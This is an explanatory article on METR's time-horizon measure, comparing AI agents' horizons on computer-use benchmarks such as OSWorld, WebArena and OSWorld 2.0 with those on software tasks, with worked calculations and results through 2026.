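# AI time horizons on computer-use tasks compared with software tasks

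## Time horizons and the computer-use benchmarks

Computer use, in AI research, means operating ordinary programs and websites as a person does, by reading the screen or page and clicking and typing. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* on 14 July 2025. It reports that the best models of that period had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer use than on software and reasoning tasks, though growing at a similar rate.

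The comparison takes a measure that METR had introduced four months earlier for software work and applies it to published scores on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld and WebArena. All of these tasks test AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them take an action, get the result and choose the next action.

### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimate it in four steps.

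METR first assembled 170 tasks of very different lengths. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours, supplied 97 of them. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems each allow a human expert eight hours. The remaining 66, which METR wrote for the study and named SWAA, are single steps that take a few seconds. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours.

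METR then timed people on the tasks, mostly hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. It used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, but METR had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks and set it at eight hours for each RE-Bench task.

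Then the agents tried every task, about eight times each, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the horizon is the human time at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

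OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR gives the average slope on its software suite as roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model at o3's level has about a 35% chance of completing a task that takes a person 220 minutes and a 65% chance of completing one that takes 55. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks that take around 22 minutes. This agrees with direct measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

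The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* came out in March 2025, before o3. The best model it tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and growth did not slow afterwards. By January 2026, software horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months. In May 2026, METR warned with its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few tasks of that length.

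A horizon of 110 minutes describes how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running record of its measurements, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Thomas Kwa lists this misreading first in his 2026 note for METR on the method's limits. He explains that a horizon is an amount of serial human labour, meaning work that has to happen in sequence. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

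A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

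### OSWorld

The software suite involves little use of graphical interfaces. Every HCAST task can be done by editing text from a command line, and most need no vision, though many require professional skill. To measure computer use, METR had to use other groups' benchmarks, mainly OSWorld.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks for real programs running on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The programs are the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor, the VS Code editor and the three main parts of LibreOffice, along with system tools such as the file manager and the terminal. Of the tasks, 268 use one program and 101 need several. The team found many of the examples in tutorials, help forums and how-to videos, and took 84 from earlier benchmarks. The set includes 30 impossible tasks, where the requested feature has been removed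 or never existed and the correct response is to declare failure.

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset to a saved state. A setup script puts the right files in place and opens the right windows, so the agent usually starts partway through somebody's work. The agent then receives the instruction and a view of the computer, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text list of the buttons, fields and other elements on screen, with their names and positions) or both. It responds with a short piece of code that moves the mouse, clicks, drags, types or presses keys. Special commands let it wait or report that the task is finished or impossible. After each action it gets a new view, and the process repeats until it stops or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

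In one of Xie and colleagues' sample tasks, a user asks the agent to clean up a computer by removing any cookies that Amazon might have saved. A script then reads Chrome's stored cookies and checks that none from amazon.com remain. Nearly every task has its own check, and scoring depends only on the final state of the machine. An agent can therefore sometimes skip the graphical interface and do the job by typing a command, which early models did comparatively well.

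For the human baseline, computer science students attempted every task. They had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds. About 29% of the tasks took under a minute, and the students succeeded on 85% of these. Another 40% took between one and three minutes, and the students succeeded on 81%. The other 30% took more than three minutes, many of them 15 minutes or more, and the students succeeded on only 50%.

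No model came close in 2024. The best score was 12.24%, by GPT-4 using the accessibility tree and no screenshots. The best score using only screenshots was 5.80%.

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI, and OSWorld gave some early evidence that they are. Xie and colleagues grouped the results of GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, by how long the tasks take people. GPT-4V succeeded on 16.8% of the tasks under a minute, 13.1% of the middle group and 4.6% of the longest. These results give little support for fitting a curve, since they come from one weak model and three coarse groups, and a model that gives up easily can score on the impossible tasks.

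Scores rose quickly after that, but the contrast with software became more striking. In spring 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the two. The best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour. Yet the best score on OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person under two minutes, was a little over 40%. Epoch AI argued that a time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it, so a figure for software does not carry over to office work.

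Two weeks after METR published its comparison, the *OSWorld* team released a new version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, to fix faulty tasks that users had reported. OSWorld 2.0, a separate set of much longer tasks, followed in June 2026. Scores from late 2026 are therefore not quite comparable with those METR used.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is older and narrower than OSWorld. It uses working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of a web store. Because the team hosts these copies itself, they stay the same from one test to the next, unlike live websites. The 812 tasks are variations on 241 templates. In a typical task, the agent has to find the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders. In others, it has to post a question in the right part of the forum or change a setting.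 As in OSWorld, the scoring is based on the answer or the resulting state of the site.

The most important factor in comparing WebArena with OSWorld is how the agent perceives the page. WebArena can supply a screenshot, but the agents in the original paper read the accessibility tree, in which every element has a number. To press "Add to Cart", the agent names element 1582 and doesn't have to locate the button on the screen. METR therefore treats WebArena as computer use through page structure and OSWorld as computer use through images. This fairly describes how most people ran them, though both benchmarks allow either kind of input.

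The best agent in the 2023 paper, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24% and took an average of 110 seconds per task.

While preparing OSWorld, Xie and colleagues collected a second set of human times by sampling 100 WebArena tasks and timing them under their own conditions. The median was 35.38 seconds and the success rate was 88%. The two sets of times differ partly because a few slow tasks raise an average but have little effect on a median, and because the two groups sampled different tasks. Either half a minute or nearly two minutes is still a defensible estimate of how long a typical WebArena task takes a person, and an AI's time horizon on the benchmark depends on which is used.

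### Whose time counts

The same difficulty affects the whole comparison, because the three sets of human times come from different kinds of people working under different conditions. METR paid specialists, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times, and counted only successful attempts. OSWorld used students, some of whom presumably had to search for menus in programs they had never opened. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would finish the same task faster.

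A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues on their own code shows how much familiarity matters. They gave real, unsolved issues from an internal project to its maintainers and to outside contractors like those whose times served as the human baselines for the software suite. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Slow human testers lengthen an AI's measured time horizon, because the tasks it can do are recorded as taking longer. If practised users had supplied the times for OSWorld, the computer-use horizons would have been even shorter and the gap with software wider. But the software times are probably too long as well. METR's contractors knew their trade but not the particular project, and METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in a day job. The two overestimates have opposite effects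 on the gap, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Very short tasks are also hard to time accurately. On software tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Its usual setup also added a few seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, so it built a separate timer for the SWAA tasks. On a 35-second web task, such overhead could make up most of the measured time.

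METR's software suite is weakest at the lengths where computer-use tasks cluster. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits what they can measure between those lengths. OSWorld's median task, at just under two minutes, falls within the gap.

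## The 2025 estimate from published scores

For its July 2025 comparison, METR estimated time horizons from scores that others had already published, and ran no agents on OSWorld or WebArena itself. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public results for many leading models and for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. They cover computer use, programming, science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving software.

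### From a score to a time horizon

METR's original method requires data on whether each model succeeded on each task, but published results are usually much less detailed. Some benchmarks, such as the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, report separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. For these benchmarks, METR can search for the horizon h and the slope β that make the scores most likely.

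OSWorld's public leaderboard gave METR only one overall score per model. A single number cannot determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR borrowed the slope from its software suite, where the average is roughly 0.6. At that slope, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR then looked for the horizon at which the logistic curve, averaged over all the tasks, matches the published score:

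s = (1/N) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ)))

Here s is the score, N is the number of tasks and tᵢ is the human time for task i. The right-hand side rises with h, so only one value of h fits, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

METR tried this shortcut on its own software suite, using only the overall scores. The resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. This was a good check of the arithmetic but a lenient test of the assumed slope of 0.6, which is the software suite's own average. LiveCodeBench was a harder test because its true slope is much steeper. There the shortcut made progress look too fast. OpenAI's o4-mini had a high overall score, so the shortcut gave it a much longer horizon than earlier models, when its real horizon was only somewhat longer.

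With a borrowed slope, METR also can't check whether a time horizon makes sense for the benchmark. Where METR could fit slopes, it left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, since human time then does little to predict which tasks a model will fail. Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, has this problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour. OSWorld could have the same problem.

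METR estimated OSWorld's task lengths by dividing the students' times in the human baseline by 0.7236, their overall success rate. If about 72% of attempts succeed, one success takes 1.38 attempts on average, so METR treated a task's length as 1.38 times the length of an attempt. It applied the same factor to every task, although the students failed much more often on long tasks than on short ones. Separate corrections would have multiplied the times for short tasks by 1.2 and those for long tasks by 2.

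To estimate the trend, METR kept only the models that had set a new record on each benchmark and fitted a line through their horizons against release date.

### The size of the gap

On software and reasoning benchmarks, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that was doubling about every four months. Computer-use horizons were only around two minutes but were doubling at a similar rate. Progress was slower in self-driving, where the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

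The post gives three estimates of the computer-use gap: 40 to 100 times in its summary, about 50 times for both OSWorld and WebArena as of March 2025 in its results, and about 100 times for OSWorld in its conclusion. Much of this variation could come from the time horizon that computer use is compared with, because two minutes is 25 times shorter than 50 minutes and 100 times shorter than 200 minutes. Thomas Kwa repeated the range of 40 to 100 times in his January 2026 note for METR and attributed the gap partly to poor perception.

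METR also describes computer use as about two years behind. This figure is based on horizons doubling every four months, the pace of 2024 and early 2025. At that pace, a 50-fold gap (5.6 doublings) would take about 23 months to close, and a 100-fold gap would take 27 months. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the 50-fold gap would take more than three years to close.

If the computer-use and software horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Both could still become much longer. METR wrote that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Starting from two minutes in March 2025, the computer-use horizon would reach one hour in November 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in January 2028 if it doubled every seven.

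The software levels in the comparison are now far out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### A worked example

The effect of the assumed slope is easiest to see with a simplification: suppose every OSWorld task takes a person the same time t. The average in METR's equation then disappears, and the horizon is

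h = t × 2^(logit(s)/β)

where logit(s) is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), the log-odds of the score. The students' median time was 112 seconds, so t is 112/0.7236, or 155 seconds.

Epoch AI gives the best score of spring 2025 as 42.5%, by UI-TARS-1.5, a model that ByteDance built to operate screens. Rounding that to 40% gives log-odds of −0.41. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, and 155 × 2^(−0.68) is 97 seconds. The exact score gives 109 seconds. Both estimates are close to METR's two minutes.

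The table repeats the calculation for three slopes and three scores. The lowest score, 12.24%, is the best result from the original OSWorld paper. The highest, 85%, is the level that Epoch AI expected models to pass by the end of 2025.

| Assumed slope | Horizon at 12.24% | Horizon at 40% | Doublings from 12.24% to 40% | Horizon at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 seconds | 77 seconds | 3.9 | 52 minutes |
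| 0.6 | 16 seconds | 97 seconds | 2.6 | 19 minutes |
| 1.0 | 40 seconds | 117 seconds | 1.6 | 9 minutes |

At a score of 40%, the slope has little effect on the estimated horizon because the log-odds, which are divided by the slope, are close to zero. A model that scored exactly 50% would have a horizon of 155 seconds at any slope. METR's estimate of the level in early 2025 was therefore robust to the choice of slope. Even the extreme slopes in the table give computer-use horizons of one to two minutes, compared with 110 minutes for o3 on software.

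The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the assumed slope and the starting score. If the two scores are a year apart, the doubling time is 4.6 months at a slope of 0.6, but about three months at 0.4 and nearly eight at 1.0. The published scores are therefore consistent with computer use either gaining on software or falling behind it. At a slope of 0.6, starting from 5.80%, the best 2024 score from screenshots alone, gives four doublings instead of 2.6.

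The original OSWorld paper's only evidence about the real slope is that GPT-4V's success rate falls from short to medium to long tasks. If typical tasks in those groups take 40, 110 and 400 seconds, which is a guess, the slope is roughly 0.4. This is a little below METR's assumption and would mean faster growth, but the evidence is thin.

OSWorld tasks differ in length, and METR's full method allows for that. Using the same three guessed lengths instead of a single one leaves the horizon at 97 seconds for a score of 40% and lowers it from 16 seconds to about 13 for a score of 12.24%. METR warns that its shortcut can produce large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, and the last column of the table shows how large. A score of 85% could mean a horizon of nine minutes or 52 minutes. Scores become less informative about the horizon as they approach OSWorld's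 maximum, and converting them then requires longer tasks or results for individual tasks.

### The limits of the data

METR lacked results for individual tasks, so it had to assume the slope instead of fitting it. Its list of experiments that would improve the comparison starts with getting these results, naming OSWorld and WebArena first.

METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up or stagnate. It counts only OSWorld in its discussion of limitations, although its results include WebArena. Kwa's January 2026 note adds real-world coffee making, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes, but one model isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

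The scores came from different set-ups. On its own suite, METR let models use computing power until their performance stopped improving. Leaderboards collect entries from many teams, with different tools around the model and no common standard of effort. Some OSWorld entries paired the main model with a small second model that located buttons on the screen. If the leaderboard entries got less performance out of their models than METR did, the measured gap is too wide. The estimate also compares the best system in each domain, and these may be different systems. UI-TARS-1.5 was a specialist model, so the gap for a general-purpose model could have been wider.

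A writer who had criticised METR's software results objected more broadly in a comment on Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The writer argues that many of the human times behind the cross-domain comparison are guesses and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks, so agreement between domains is weak evidence that the trend is real. METR's description of its data partly supports this. The LiveCodeBench times, for example, are rough medians from Kwa's own practice for job interviews. The objection is weaker against the gap between OSWorld and METR's software suite, because people attempted every OSWorld task and most of the software tasks. It is stronger against the claim that growth rates are similar, since heavy training on the benchmarks could produce fast growth in all of them.

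### Counting failed human attempts

METR corrected the OSWorld times for human failures but did not correct the times for its software suite. It explains that many people failed software tasks for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise or not trying hard. It acknowledges that this difference in method may make software horizons look too short compared with those in other domains.

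*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late 2026) reanalyzed the software results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised software horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's correction to OSWorld was 38%, in the middle of that range.

Treating both sides alike therefore widens the gap. On software tasks, o3's horizon of 110 minutes is 68 times the computer-use horizon of 97 seconds. Counting failed attempts on the software side as well raises the ratio to between 87 and 100. Removing the correction from OSWorld instead cuts the computer-use horizon to 70 seconds and gives a ratio of 94. Either change adds only about two months of lag at a four-month doubling time.

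Other errors in the human times could matter more. People vary a good deal in how long they take to do the same task, and ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as this variation would move software horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A gap of 50 times could then be anywhere from 22 to 115. No plausible error of this kind removes the gap, but METR's "about 50" and "about 100" both fall within that range, so the difference between them means little. The software doubling time was much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

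### Minutes and difficulty

Even an exact ratio of minutes might not show how far apart two abilities are. METR's model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's software data, using 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how difficult the tasks were for the models and let the relationship between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

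The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Software tasks that take a person half an hour are, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fitting. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it gave better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon lies outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

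This stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between the 2-minute computer-use horizon and the 100-minute software horizon in the 2025 comparison. If computer-use tasks followed the same curve, a ratio of 50 would greatly overstate how much better models had to become. The flat stretch also makes the two-year lag less certain, because the lag depends on when models had software horizons of around two minutes. Models in that range date from around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so two years is about right, but the new analysis changes their horizons the most.

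However, the curve describes software tasks, and the curve for computer use may be different. Two minutes of clicking through menus may be harder or easier for a model than two minutes of reading code. Nguyen and Fithian also cite April 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that were also true of OSWorld, the plain success rate would be more informative than a horizon.

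## What tests of agents have shown since 2025

Since METR's comparison, agents have gone from failing most OSWorld tasks to passing more of them than the students who set the human baseline. Software horizons also grew quickly, and the tests don't clearly show that the gap between computer use and software has closed. The gap is hard to estimate because OSWorld has become too easy to measure a horizon, while the best agents still fail most of the much longer tasks in its successor.

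### OSWorld-Verified from 36% to 86%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the OSWorld team's official table of verified results for OSWorld-Verified as of 7 August 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, scored 35.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in autumn 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026. All three worked without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code.

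The students in the original study completed 72.36% of the tasks. Simular, a company that builds agents, passed that figure in December 2025 with a system that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them, scoring 72.6%. Single models followed in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3, a model specialized for operating screens, scored 80.4%. The highest entry, at 90.2%, is a framework from Intelligence Indeed that can also run code. The comparison with people is rough because the students worked on the tasks before they were corrected, in programs they had never used.

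Newer models also benefit more from longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 steps and 62.9% with 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score did not improve when the limit was raised beyond 50 steps.

### The same models on software

Four models have both an OSWorld-Verified score and a horizon on METR's original software suite, so the two domains can be compared using the same model instead of the best systems in each. The computer-use horizons below are illustrations, not METR estimates, and assume, as in the earlier worked example, that every OSWorld task takes a person 155 seconds and that the slope is 0.6. The software horizons come from METR's early 2026 table, which lists 94 minutes for o3 instead of the earlier 110.

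| Model | OSWorld-Verified score | Computer-use horizon | Software horizon | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | 38 seconds | 94 minutes | 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% | 79 seconds | 56 minutes | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 117 seconds | 75 minutes | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 5 minutes | 122 minutes | 25 |

Results for the three Claude models suggest that the gap narrowed during 2025, but this depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.4, the ratio falls from 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a slope of 1.0, it is about 33 for both.

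The figure for o3 depends even more on the tools used with the model. Pairing o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates elements on the screen, raised its score from 23.0% to 51.0%. Simular's Agent S2.5 framework raised it to 56.0%, which corresponds to a horizon of about three and a half minutes and reduces the gap from 150-fold to less than 30-fold. Much of the original gap therefore came from running o3 without help in using a screen.

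### Why 86% does not fix a horizon

The same formula gives Claude Fable 5 a computer-use horizon of about 21 minutes with a slope of 0.6, 9 minutes with a slope of 1.0, and an hour with a slope of 0.4. For the best systems in early 2025, which scored about 40%, the three slopes gave estimates within a minute of each other.

Faulty tasks add to the problem. If one in ten OSWorld tasks were impossible to pass because the task or its checking script was wrong, Claude Fable 5 would have passed 86 of every 90 passable tasks, or 95.6%. At a slope of 0.6, its horizon would rise from 21 minutes to about 90 minutes. Across the three slopes, the horizon would range from 22 minutes to nearly nine hours.

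Chance also affects the scores. Most entries come from a single run, and with 369 tasks, a score of 86% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. At a slope of 0.6, that margin alone is consistent with any horizon from about 15 to 31 minutes. A benchmark whose typical task takes a person two and a half minutes can show that a model's horizon is much longer than that, but not how much longer.

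### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks of the original OSWorld, also from XLANG Lab, with whole workflows. Its 108 tasks have a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

In one task, the agent has to claim expenses for a conference trip. It must read a reimbursement policy, find the receipts in a mailbox, check them against bank records and copy an employee number from an old report. Then it fills in the form, attaches documents and submits the claim. An email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

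A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. The team hosts 31 websites for the tasks, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services, so it can control their contents and check the results. If a task leaves out information the agent needs, the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model given only certain facts. Two people then worked through each task to check that it could be solved and that the scoring was fair, and the team ran several leading agents on it to find loopholes.

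Scoring compares the final state of the machine with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. Most are automatic checks of files and records. A language model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, while binary completion requires all of them. In one run of the expenses task, the agent submitted the claim after 493 steps with a few small errors and missing images. It earned a partial score of 0.76 but failed under binary completion. Epoch AI also uses binary completion in its chart of results.

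The table shows results from June 2026 with a limit of 500 steps. It also gives each model's OSWorld-Verified score where there is one for the model by itself. The first three models could take several actions per step, and the others took one.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 18.2% | 48.9% |
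| GPT-5.5 | – | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The short-task benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, no longer separates some models that differ greatly on longer tasks. The bottom four models score within about three points of one another on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score of the four, yet it completes three times as many long tasks as Qwen 3.7 Plus and has nearly twice its partial score on them.

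More effort helped only up to a point. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8's best result cost about $72 per task, nearly three times as much as GPT-5.5's. The June tests did not include Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, the two leading single models on OSWorld-Verified in August, so the scores understate what later models can do.

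XLANG Lab also broke down binary completion by human time for four models:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
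| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single task changes a group's percentage by four to six points, so the small differences between groups mean nothing. The overall decline is clear, and it gives some evidence about the slope for computer use, which METR had to take from software tasks. If we guess that typical tasks in the five groups take 30, 65, 112, 150 and 240 minutes, a logistic curve fitted to GPT-5.5's results has a slope of about 0.65, close to METR's 0.6. The curve gives a 50% horizon of about 11 minutes, far shorter than most of the tasks. If the shortest group typically takes 20 minutes instead of 30, the slope falls to 0.5 and the horizon to about 5 minutes.

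### Software horizons in 2026

Tasks that were too easy also limited METR's software measurements. Early in 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Horizons on the new suite were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the human times for the others.

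Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of just under 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, she wrote that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative.

In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated the 12-hour figure in several ways and found it sensitive to choices in the analysis. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success cuts it to 9 hours. Better results shorten the horizon here because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Allowing for errors in the human times might take off another 30%, though METR can't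 rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Most of the recalculated figures fall within the original confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A month earlier, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research problem.

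Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that models' abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful.

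On the task suite that METR enlarged in early 2026, the longest software horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Progress on OSWorld-Verified is consistent with that pace, but also with much slower or faster growth. If the slope is 0.6, the computer-use horizon doubled four times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5's entry in August 2026, or about every 4.4 months. The doubling time would be about three months at a slope of 0.4 and about seven months at a slope of 1.0.

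Equal doubling times might not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in software tasks. If computer-use tasks share it, agents gained most of their extra minutes on those tasks with little improvement in ability, while software horizons were already past that range.

### A rough ratio for 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 has a score on both OSWorld benchmarks, and scores at two very different task lengths can fix both the slope and the horizon. With typical lengths of 2.6 minutes for OSWorld-Verified and 96 minutes for OSWorld 2.0, the same h and β have to satisfy two equations:

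h = 2.6 × 2^(logit(0.835)/β)

h = 96 × 2^(logit(0.206)/β)

The log-odds of the two scores are 1.62 and −1.35. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives

β = (1.62 + 1.35) / log₂(96/2.6) = 0.57

and h is then about 19 minutes. If no agent could pass one OSWorld-Verified task in ten, the slope rises to 0.75 and the horizon to about 27 minutes. This is a much narrower range than OSWorld-Verified gives alone, but it treats the two benchmarks as a single scale, with tasks that differ only in length.

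After its May 2026 update, METR's running record had no software horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it doesn't list Claude Opus 4.8 either. The most closely related model with a measured software horizon is Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. That is about 40 times Claude Opus 4.8's computer-use horizon of 19 minutes, at the bottom of METR's 2025 range of 40 to 100 times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone puts the ratio anywhere from 17 to more than 200. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer and probably has a longer software horizon than Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the true ratio larger.

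The design of OSWorld 2.0 probably has the opposite effect. Its tasks focus on ten kinds of difficulty that the team thought earlier benchmarks had neglected, such as information that is never stated outright and records that contradict each other. METR's software tasks are mostly self-contained and clearly specified. A ratio between results on the two sets of tasks therefore reflects both the difficulty of using a computer and the difficulty of messy work, which might also make software tasks harder for an agent.

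Binary completion is also strict. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would complete only a quarter of its tasks. METR also scores attempts as pass or fail, so binary completion is closer to its method than partial scoring is, but the number of separate things that can go wrong in a task matters as much as the scoring rule. Treating Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% as a success rate would give a horizon of about two hours and a ratio of only six. That would be too generous, because an expense claim with half its fields correct should not count as half a success.

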